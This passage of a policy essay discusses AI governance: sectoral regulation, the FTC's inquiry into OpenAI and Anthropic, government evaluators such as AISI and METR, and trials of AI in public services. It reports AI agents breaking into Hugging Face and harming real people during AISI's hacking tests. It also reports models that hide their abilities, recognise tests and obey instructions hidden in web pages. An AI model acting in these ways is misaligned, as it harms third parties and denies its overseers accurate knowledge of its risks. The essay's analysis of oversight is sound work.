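Timing has been a bigger problem. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties less than a week before many of them were due to start. Providers of AI for listed uses such as hiring got 16 extra months, until December 2027, and makers of regulated products got an extra year, until August 2028. The European Commission pointed out when it proposed a delay that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

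In the meantime, a European unfairly rejected by hiring software can still rely on discrimination and data-protection law. Sectoral regulation has a practical advantage because older laws like these already apply. But a sector regulator with no deadline can put off AI rules indefinitely, whereas the EU had a deadline and had to amend the law to move it.

### Horowitz and Kahn's alternative to nuclear-style control

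Some leaders of AI companies have proposed an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Horowitz and Kahn reject the idea in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel and share Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium for a cartel to control.

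Their more distinctive argument is that AI gains strategic value differently from nuclear weapons. Even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, so inspectors have an obvious threshold to keep countries from crossing. The value of AI instead rises gradually with performance, as the value of engines and aircraft carriers did. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence could one day give its creator a lasting advantage, but they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

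The sector-by-sector proposal would upgrade the institutions that already oversee consumer products, bank loans and weapons testing. Its models include the FDA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards that national authorities enforce. The FDA can keep a product off the market, so it is a stricter model than the proposal's emphasis on standards and best practices suggests.

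Sector rules mostly influence organisations that want to operate legally. A hospital will follow the FDA's conditions, but someone using an open-weight model to make a pathogen will not seek authorisation. Horowitz and Kahn think it is still uncertain how real that danger is. If it is real, governments will need defences such as DNA screening in addition to sector rules.

### What many regulators cost

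Sectoral regulation is a form of polycentric governance, in which many regulators and institutions share oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor favour it, ideally with some competition between regulators. One agency's mistake then affects only part of the economy, and other agencies can copy whatever works.

Sector-by-sector regulation raises costs for companies when regulators make overlapping or contradictory demands, and for governments because each agency needs its own AI specialists. The risk is greater if companies can choose their regulator, because agencies may compete for them by relaxing oversight. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and relied on fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the agency.

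A government can prevent this shopping around by assigning each use of AI to one regulator. That is fairly easy for an eye test, but harder for a product with no fixed use.

### Agents, gaps and unreleased models

Suppose an AI agent reorders a patient's medicine, disputes the bill with an insurer and pays the rest from a bank account. If it gets all three tasks wrong, separate health, insurance and banking regulators might each receive a complaint. A single flaw in the model, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in web pages, could have caused all three mistakes, but each regulator would see only one of them. To find a common cause, the regulators would need a shared technical team, or at least a routine way to compare cases.

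Other harms don't fall within any sector. For instance, no American agency is specifically responsible for overseeing people's emotional attachment to chatbots. General consumer law can fill some of these gaps, usually after the harm has happened. On 14 October 2026, a group of state attorneys general used consumer law to sue OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

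Sectoral regulation is weakest before deployment. Zheng (2026) notes in *美国前沿模型面临“安全执法”* that the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. No sector regulator had a reason to inspect it, because it was not a medical device, a vehicle or a financial product. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had neglected dangers that arise during testing, which is a serious problem for this part of their agenda.

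Governments could treat frontier model development as a separate sector. They already inspect laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, whether or not the research leads to a product. Inspectors could similarly check how AI developers contain and monitor their models, without deciding who may use AI. This would be closer to a central AI regulator than many supporters of sectoral rules want, but it would cover only a few companies.

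### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The United States has no such inspectorate, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using a 1938 ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi reports that the FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

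To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company misled ordinary consumers about something likely to affect their choices. To prove unfairness, it must show actual or likely substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. The Hugging Face break-in fits these standards awkwardly, because the main victim was another company and the main model was not for sale. Zheng mentions OpenAI's admission that 53 images from ChatGPT users ended up outside the company. If OpenAI's privacy policy led users to expect otherwise, the FTC would have a more conventional case.

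The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, used to read this law narrowly. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that two years earlier Ferguson had opposed penalising Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the law required proof of substantial injury, not just the possibility that customers would misuse the tool. Under his leadership, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order in 2025. He now says that companies are responsible for what their agents do. The two positions are compatible, because Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, while OpenAI was running its own agents.

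Consumer law is attractive partly because hacking law fits even worse. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking law is poorly equipped to deal with autonomous agents. The main federal statute applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer, and possibly nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in.

Zweifel-Keegan also expects the FTC to enforce the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in September. The FTC could do this because breaking a public promise can count as deception. Enforcement would give the commitments some force, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less next time.

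In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court made it riskier for agencies to read their old powers broadly, ruling that they need clear authority from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political importance. Brookings warns that this decision and a later one in a fishing case severely limit what agencies can do about AI. The FTC is probably on safer ground pursuing one company's false statement than setting general rules for how developers contain their models. It also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the 1938 ban, but must first obtain an order and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

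An order could still matter a great deal. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The company also expects the government to scrutinise it more than its rivals. People at other AI companies have received demands for testimony too, so there is little evidence of unequal treatment. But a broadly worded law gives an agency wide freedom to choose its targets, and Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force.

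Ferguson says this is not the time for new laws. Without a new law, the FTC has to argue that failing to contain an unreleased model was unfair or deceptive to consumers, and a court may not agree.

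## Government capacity to understand and oversee AI

The FTC's subpoenas may produce thousands of pages about how OpenAI and Anthropic contain their models. Someone in the government then has to understand those pages well enough to notice what is missing.

Suppose officials want to know whether a new model could help a hacker shut down a power grid. They need technical staff who can design a realistic test and access to the model before its release, ideally without its safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. They need enough computing power to run the test many times, because a model may fail nine attempts and succeed on the tenth. They also need legal authority to obtain the developer's own test results and incident logs. If the model turns out to be dangerous, another agency has to act, for instance by requiring grid operators to install a fix.

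A government can have most of this capacity and still fail because it lacks one part. Australia had an AI Safety Institute when OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, but the institute heard about it nine days later. Access to models also has to continue after release, because developers update them and people find uses that nobody tested.

### Britain, the United States and the EU

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the government's technology department. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

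| | AISI (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About £66 million | $10 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Very small, with no permanent director | Over 125 in 2025, only some of them working on safety |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal right to evaluate models on the EU market |
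| Power to demand information | None | None | Yes, backed by fines |
| Recent output | Hacking tests, research on monitoring, advice for developers | Had stopped publishing its reports by August 2026 | A code of practice, and questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents |

The American centre is in the worst state. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope being closer to the president will bring the centre more money.

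When the centre stops publishing, people outside the government lose useful information. In 2025 the centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. A hospital choosing an open-weight model would want to know this, and few could test for it themselves.

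The Trump administration relies mainly on AI companies to oversee AI. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. In the accord, the administration asks developers for what Trump called "tremendous self-policing", but by November it had not explained how it would monitor them. Daws (2026) adds in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

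Self-regulation can work, but it usually needs a competent government agency behind it. American stockbrokers have a self-regulatory body that can fine them or expel them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and inspects its work. CAISSI could hardly do the same for AI on $10 million a year, a tenth of the value of Anthropic's usage credits for Project Glasswing alone.

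AISI also depends on the companies' goodwill. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it does not intend to impose requirements, though it hopes the practices it develops with companies will later inform formal standards. Voluntary access can still be extensive. For example, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills with the safeguards off. The institute can also use Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 advanced chips. But closed models normally run on their developers' servers, and a developer that disliked the results could refuse to provide its next model.

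The EU AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model through the developer's servers or source code, and order a company to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, it can make the company withdraw the model from the EU market. These powers are weaker for a model that a company uses only internally, which is why lawyers disagreed about the Hugging Face break-in. The office also has to recruit people who can use the powers well, and its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic will be an early test.

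Even a well-funded evaluator can cause harm. In August, AISI reported that agents it was testing for hacking ability had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as an attacker. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests while several of its teams, with help from Britain's cybersecurity agency, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. It was ready to resume most evaluations around the end of September. During the pause, Britain had less information about the most dangerous hacking abilities.

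### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit, has had unusually close access to Anthropic, so its reviews are a good guide to what such access can achieve. It reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the danger that models would pursue aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

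Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. That main reason weakens as models become more capable. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk.

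Jurkovic and colleagues also found examples in the internal version that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. So a well-informed outsider can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion, and whether the public account matches the private one. METR had already made the first check on an earlier report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from AI-run research. The claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

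In November METR reviewed the same topic in the August report, this time after seeing extensive private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low. But the reviewers thought it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than double, so readers could not have known how close to double its estimate was. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Given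 the uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, so "about two" would have been a fairer summary.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its whole review in October, when it had seen little private evidence, but in November, after seeing much more, it had to leave out most of the best evidence. A government evaluator could partly avoid this trade-off, because officials can act on confidential evidence without publishing it.

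METR also can't compel Anthropic to act. If a model crosses one of the company's thresholds, Anthropic decides what happens next, and it can rewrite its policy. Policy advocate Nathan Calvin has complained that the latest version drops an earlier commitment to slow down or stop if Anthropic can't show that the risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

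In September Amodei promised evaluators such as METR "employee-like access" and compared them with the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, works in a building that also hosts employees of AI companies, and has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and people at those companies. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, who work for an agency that can order the bank to change.

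That criticism is mostly right about authority, but METR was hardly deferential in its reviews. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the strength of the evidence in February, October and November. A bigger weakness is that companies can decline to take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which volunteered. A developer with more to hide would probably have declined.

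Even with legal authority, governments would still face a scientific problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a behavioural test because it was trained to pass such tests. Anthropic's report lists similar doubts, including that models may conceal abilities and may recognise tests more often than the company believes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening.

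Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to talk about auditing companies' safety claims, and wants the companies to publish more evidence so that researchers can work out better methods. Officials with full access to a model would still have to make decisions without knowing how dangerous it was.

### Why governments neglect resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that restricting AI companies is politically easier than building resilience. A president can restrict companies without waiting for Congress, for example by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the president broad powers over industry. Building resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. Officials also have to build warning systems and get information quickly to hospitals, utilities and everyone else who must act on it.

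Kapoor and Narayanan blame the shortage of state capacity in the United States on decades of added procedures and "veto points", stages where someone can block a decision. Restrictions also feel fairer, because the companies that create the risk bear the cost. Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that people with opposite views of AI support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Their example of progress was a letter in which members of Congress asked for better coordination on cyber risks.

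These advocates of resilience want governments to rely on it, but they also explain that the American government is bad at nearly everything it requires. They propose that the country get better at ordinary policymaking, which would also help with later technologies. That is a reasonable long-term goal, but it doesn't help an official who has to deal with a dangerous model within the next year.

Restrictions also require more government capacity than this account implies. A president can ban exports of a chip quickly, but officials then have to trace shipments, investigate shell companies and persuade other countries to cooperate. Enforcing a rule against releasing dangerous model weights requires experts who can tell which weights are dangerous. A government that lacks this capacity can announce restrictions sooner than other policies, but it will carry them out badly too.

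Another advantage of resilience is that partial progress still helps. If 40 per cent of hospitals improve their security, those hospitals are safer, whereas keeping a model's weights from 40 per cent of criminals achieves very little. But without state capacity, the resilience agenda would mainly protect organisations that already have the money and staff to improve on their own, which are the ones that need it least. Microsoft will patch its own products whatever Congress does, but a rural clinic may not replace its old equipment without help, and no company will stockpile respirators for a whole country.

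The no-regret label is harder to defend for the same reason. Early warning systems may help in every future, but only if somebody builds them. A government that rejected a workable restriction because it expected to become resilient, but then never funded the resilience measures, would have good reason to regret that decision.

Kapoor and Narayanan's diagnosis does not fit CAISI very well, which is mildly encouraging. The centre lost a director because the executive branch removed them within days, not because of anyone's veto. This suggests that the executive branch faces too few constraints, not too many. Congress could also increase the centre's budget eightfold, to roughly the British level, for about $70 million more a year. That is a small sum for the federal government, and Congress could spend it without first reforming American administration.

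### Building the capacity

Britain's experience suggests that pay matters. AISI adds a technical allowance to civil service salaries, and in 2025 it advertised senior research posts at up to £145,000, roughly double the basic salary for the grade. It has recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The leading companies pay far more, so access to unreleased models and the chance to do public service presumably also attract people to the institute.

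A hiring drive under President Joe Biden brought more than 200 AI specialists into the US federal government by mid-2024. Many left or lost their jobs in early 2025, partly because new federal employees are easy to dismiss during their probationary period. Faster hiring is of limited use unless the jobs last. Better selection would also help. Agencies have often let personnel officers screen engineers using the applicants' own ratings of their skills. A law passed in December 2024 pushes agencies to use practical assessments, with specialists helping to judge the candidates.

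Secondments are quicker than permanent hiring. American law already lets universities and many nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies for up to four years. The agency gets current expertise without matching a company's salary, and the secondee can return to their old job. But secondees may hesitate to offend a future employer or funder, so agencies should probably keep people on loan from AI companies away from decisions about those companies.

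Governments can also contract with outside evaluators in advance. If an agency starts looking for a contractor only when a worrying model appears, the purchasing process could use up the three months or so before an open-weight model catches up. Under a standing contract, the agency could order a test the same week. A government contract could also give a group like METR a client with legal powers and no interest in a flattering result, which it lacks at Anthropic. In 2025 the EU AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It is too early to judge how well the EU's contracts work.

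Smaller regulators could share specialists, since a health regulator and a banking regulator don't each need a full team that can investigate a language model. Four British regulators, covering competition, finance, privacy and communications, have cooperated on digital regulation since 2020. In 2024 they began a one-year trial of joint advice for companies whose AI products fell under more than one of them. The trial shows that regulators can coordinate their answers to a company's questions. Investigating a faulty model together would be harder, because they would have to share confidential evidence and agree on which of them should act.

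The cheapest reform would entitle an AI institute to a written reply when it sends recommendations based on its evaluations to energy, health and financial regulators. The US transportation department must already reply in writing within 90 days to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board. The board cannot force anyone to comply, yet recipients have adopted roughly four in five of its recommendations. An AI institute would need a much shorter deadline, because an open-weight model could catch up in about 90 days.

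## Government use of AI in public services

Critics of the race view want governments to use AI as well as regulate it, partly because many public services are slow and often make mistakes. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 44 per cent of refusals of SNAP benefits (American food aid) are incorrect. When unemployment claims surged during the pandemic, the share of benefits paid on time fell from 90 to 52 per cent.

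Narayanan and Kapoor add, in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that tax and welfare rules are so complicated that many people already ask commercial chatbots about them. If governments never offer an alternative, private companies end up doing part of their job with less accountability. Someone can appeal against a benefits office's decision, but has little recourse if a chatbot's wrong answer leads them not to apply.

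Using AI also teaches officials about it first-hand, but this is a weaker reason to adopt it than it seems. An official who uses a chatbot to summarise emails will learn that it sometimes makes things up, but not whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

### A benefits claim in Colorado

Magesh and colleagues built and tested an AI tool with Colorado's labour department, which handles claims for unemployment benefit. The claimant and the former employer each explain how the job ended. An official called an adjudicator decides whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and lost the job through no fault of their own. If the accounts differ, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions, and the exchange can take weeks.

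The researchers watched adjudicators at work to choose a task for the AI. Many adjudicators kept private spreadsheets of questions, which they copied, pasted and edited for each claim. The researchers therefore had the AI draft questions and left the decision to the adjudicator. For example, if a worker quits a night job and mentions short staffing on the form, one model suggests staffing as a follow-up topic. If the adjudicator selects it, a second model drafts questions, such as whether the worker had complained to a manager, and the adjudicator edits them.

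The department had millions of past cases, but adjudicators had written many of the questions in a hurry. So the researchers used examples from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced, and had a larger model tidy up the wording. They then trained the question-writing model on 46,000 examples.

For privacy reasons, the department had to keep claimants' records on its own secure system, so it could not use closed models hosted by their developers. The researchers chose a small version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, although stronger closed models were available.

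Eight adjudicators then tested the tool on past claims, alternating between weeks with it and weeks without it. All eight called it useful, but it saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Six quality reviewers, who didn't know how each set of questions had been written, saw no clear improvement either.

Without a control group, the department might have thought the tool was a success. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to the ones adjudicators had originally sent, by 54 per cent to 31. But they also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the original ones, by 56 per cent to 26. The participants may have been unusually skilled, or may have worked more carefully because they had no backlog and knew that researchers were watching. The tool seemed to help two adjudicators who said it often suggested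 topics they would have missed. Two people are weak evidence, but a department that has to hire many beginners in a recession might want to test this further.

Nobody could lose benefits in the trial because it used old claims. Before using the tool on live claims, the department would have to train adjudicators to reject bad drafts. Claimants can already appeal to a judge, and a quality team checks a random sample of decisions every quarter. But a claimant may not realise that the adjudicator didn't ask a question that would have won the case, so the department should keep the AI's drafts alongside the final versions.

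Appeals are also a slow remedy when a system repeats the same mistake. In 2013 Michigan began using a model to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. It led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. Regularly checking a sample of the accusations would probably have exposed the problem much sooner than individual appeals.

### Minutes saved and work done

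From September to December 2024, 20,000 British officials tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of a working day. That figure comes from a survey with 7,115 responses and no comparison group. Staff chose a range for the time they saved, and analysts used the midpoint of each range, counting "more than an hour" as 60 minutes.

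The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, looked more closely at its own 1,000 licences in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). About 300 people kept diaries of their tasks. Analysts counted time as lost if people didn't use Copilot's output, or did the task only because they had Copilot. By this measure, Copilot saved 1.3 hours per written document but lost half an hour per generated image.

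The department also watched six people with Copilot and five without it do some of the same tasks. Copilot users summarised reports in 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others, and did it better. Their data analysis in Excel took 25 minutes, compared with 21, and was less accurate, even though diary-keepers had reported saving time on data analysis. The groups were tiny, but the mismatch is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own time savings.

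The department found no evidence that the time savings had made it more productive, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 26-minute figure. Some staff spent the time they saved on training or a lunchtime walk, which may benefit them but doesn't increase the number of applications processed. The department also couldn't measure total output against a proper comparison group, so it could easily have missed a gain of a few per cent.

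The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares 1,716 users with 2,535 non-users and estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. But the users had volunteered or been nominated, so they may have been keener or better with technology, and both groups reported their own times. The trial also left out frontline staff, such as those in jobcentres, so it can't show whether anyone on benefits got a faster or more accurate service.

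*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) measured the work directly in a smaller experiment. Public-sector staff with AI completed a document task 34 per cent faster and scored 17 per cent higher for quality. On a data task, their quality scores were 12 per cent lower and they saved no significant time. Newer models are much better at analysing data, so that weakness may have disappeared.

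Evaluations are often published too late to help with such questions. The business department finished testing another AI tool, Redbox, in March 2025 and published its evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), 18 months later. By then AI companies had replaced their models several times.

Officials have adopted some tools on a large scale before anyone has published good measurements of their benefits. Probation officers in England and Wales use Justice Transcribe to record and summarise meetings with offenders. They had used it to summarise over 1.2 million meetings by late July 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026). The ministry's estimates of hours saved assume a saving of about 10 minutes per meeting, a figure it calls illustrative, according to Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised*.

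The National Audit Office, which checks British public spending, published *Productivity improvement*, a case study of the tool, in October. It includes an estimate that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. This is plausible given how much officers use the tool. They summarised roughly 400,000 meetings in eight weeks from early June, or about 2.6 million a year, so saving 10 minutes on each would save around 430,000 hours. If officers saved only five minutes because they had to correct the summaries, the total would halve. The ministry could measure the saving by timing officers with and without the tool. It would also need to check whether they spend the extra time supervising offenders.

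### Better answers without faster ones

An experiment in Los Angeles found that AI saved no time but made the work much more accurate, almost the opposite of the result in the Copilot trials. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations 45 difficult questions about SNAP rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment (yes, if the client is elderly or disabled). Some caseworkers worked alone, while others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers controlled.

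Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 76 per cent for those given suggestions by a chatbot that was right at least 96 per cent of the time. Both groups took just under 40 seconds per question, so a survey of time savings would have missed the improvement.

Wrong suggestions did a lot of damage, especially on questions that caseworkers could usually answer themselves. The last column of this table, calculated from the other three, shows how often a chatbot must be right before caseworkers do better with it than without it.

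| Question | Caseworkers alone | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The figures for easy questions come from only four questions, so 81 per cent is a rough estimate. But the pattern makes sense, because a mediocre adviser helps people who would otherwise guess and harms those who already know the answer. An agency might therefore offer a chatbot for unusual cases and discourage its use for routine ones.

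The caseworkers' ratings of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. Even when every suggestion was right, the caseworkers answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly, because they often ignored the suggestion. A better model would not solve the whole problem. The researchers suggest adding exact quotations from the rules so that caseworkers can check an answer, and are testing whether this helps.

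The simulated chatbot was modelled on a real one, which correctly answered 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions but only 76 per cent of a sample it had to answer in its own words. Caseworkers tended to use the real chatbot less over a 14-week pilot, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. An agency that counts only how many staff have access to a tool would miss this decline in use.

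### Moving too fast

A caseworker can question a chatbot's answer before passing it on, but New York City removed that check in 2023 when it offered a chatbot directly to business owners. The chatbot told them they could take a share of their employees' tips and refuse cash, both of which were illegal. A partner in the company that helped build it said the question in every conversation with officials had been "How do we get to yes?" (The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active*, 2024).

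The city kept the chatbot online for almost two years after journalists exposed these errors, adding warnings and correcting some answers. The city's technology office eventually claimed accuracy of over 95 per cent, but the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that this figure left out some of the questions users had asked. Including them reduced the accuracy to between 85 and 93 per cent in August 2025. Auditors also got different answers when they typed "nyc" instead of "NYC". The only evidence of adversarial testing they received was a one-page summary from 2023.

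New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, called the city's AI chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump set up in January 2025 to cut spending, for "many dubious applications" of AI. In one case, reported that June by the investigative news organisation ProPublica, a DOGE engineer used AI to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, and it valued some contracts worth $35,000 at $34 million each. In November 2025, the head of the federal personnel office said that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised entity.

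### Moving too slowly

The opposite mistake is to demand so many assessments and approvals that officials give up on useful tools. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, calls this a "procedure fetish". Agencies add procedures to make their decisions look legitimate, but Bagley argues that they lose legitimacy if they do their jobs badly. In 2024 he and Daniel Ho of Stanford University warned that heavy federal AI rules could disrupt even ordinary uses, such as reading addresses on mail.

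Ho was also one of the researchers on the Colorado trial, which took months of work. The two positions are consistent because the department learned something from testing a tool on old claims that it couldn't have learned otherwise, whereas a form that nobody uses to make a decision only causes delay. New York could have tested its chatbot on questions about tips and housing in an afternoon.

Federal policy has since moved somewhat toward Bagley's position. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the Biden administration's AI rules for federal agencies with two shorter memoranda. Each agency must appoint a chief AI officer and publish a yearly list of its AI uses. Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" uses, where an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety, including access to public services. Agencies must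 test these systems in advance, assess their effects, train the operators, monitor the results and offer people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

Most of these duties are sensible, but the definition of high-impact might exclude a tool like Colorado's because it only drafts questions, even though a missing question could change the decision. The memoranda also bind only federal agencies, so Colorado's labour department and New York's city government have to follow their own rules.

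### Suppliers and skills

The second memorandum tells agencies to avoid depending on one supplier, for instance by keeping control of their data and making sure they can move it. Low prices make dependence harder to avoid. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. The offers let agencies experiment cheaply, but staff who have built their work around one product may find it hard to switch when the price rises.

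Britain has the same problem on a larger scale. Its public sector spends over £26 billion a year on digital technology, and the government has merged three central teams into an expanded Government Digital Service to coordinate the work. In June 2026 Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in *Rewiring the state* that the government had a vision but no clear plan, and that its talk of saving £45 billion a year was hype. The committee also found that the public sector depended on a few large companies, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and thought the government was "worryingly comfortable" with this.

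That dependence can extend to evaluation. In the Copilot trials, departments used Microsoft's own dashboard to measure how often staff used the product. This was convenient and probably accurate, but an agency should be able to collect such basic information without the seller's help.

Using more suppliers does not make up for a lack of in-house staff. New York City hired about 50 suppliers for MyCity, the $100 million online portal that included the chatbot, because it lacked the staff to build the portal itself. Auditors found that the city had also managed the project and its suppliers poorly. The city's technology office disputed this finding but agreed that a larger in-house team would help. Its budget plan included 24 permanent staff to replace 16 consultants.

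Agencies also need people who know the subject well enough to notice when AI is wrong. Unemployment law is so complicated that one Californian adjudicator still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. If beginners let a model write their questions from the first day, they may never learn which facts decide a case. No trial described here lasted long enough to show whether this happens. An agency could guard against this by having staff handle a random share of cases without AI. This would maintain their skills and give the agency a permanent comparison group for checking whether the tool still helps.

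## Economy-wide adoption as a national strategy

Many critics of the race view think a country would gain more from getting AI into its factories, shops and hospitals than from building the best model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the fullest historical case for this in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and works well alongside other inventions. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology furthest gains the most, whoever invented it, because the technology can eventually raise productivity almost everywhere in an economy. He rejects the "leading sector" theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating a fast-growing new industry before its rivals do, because even a very successful industry is a small share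 of an economy.

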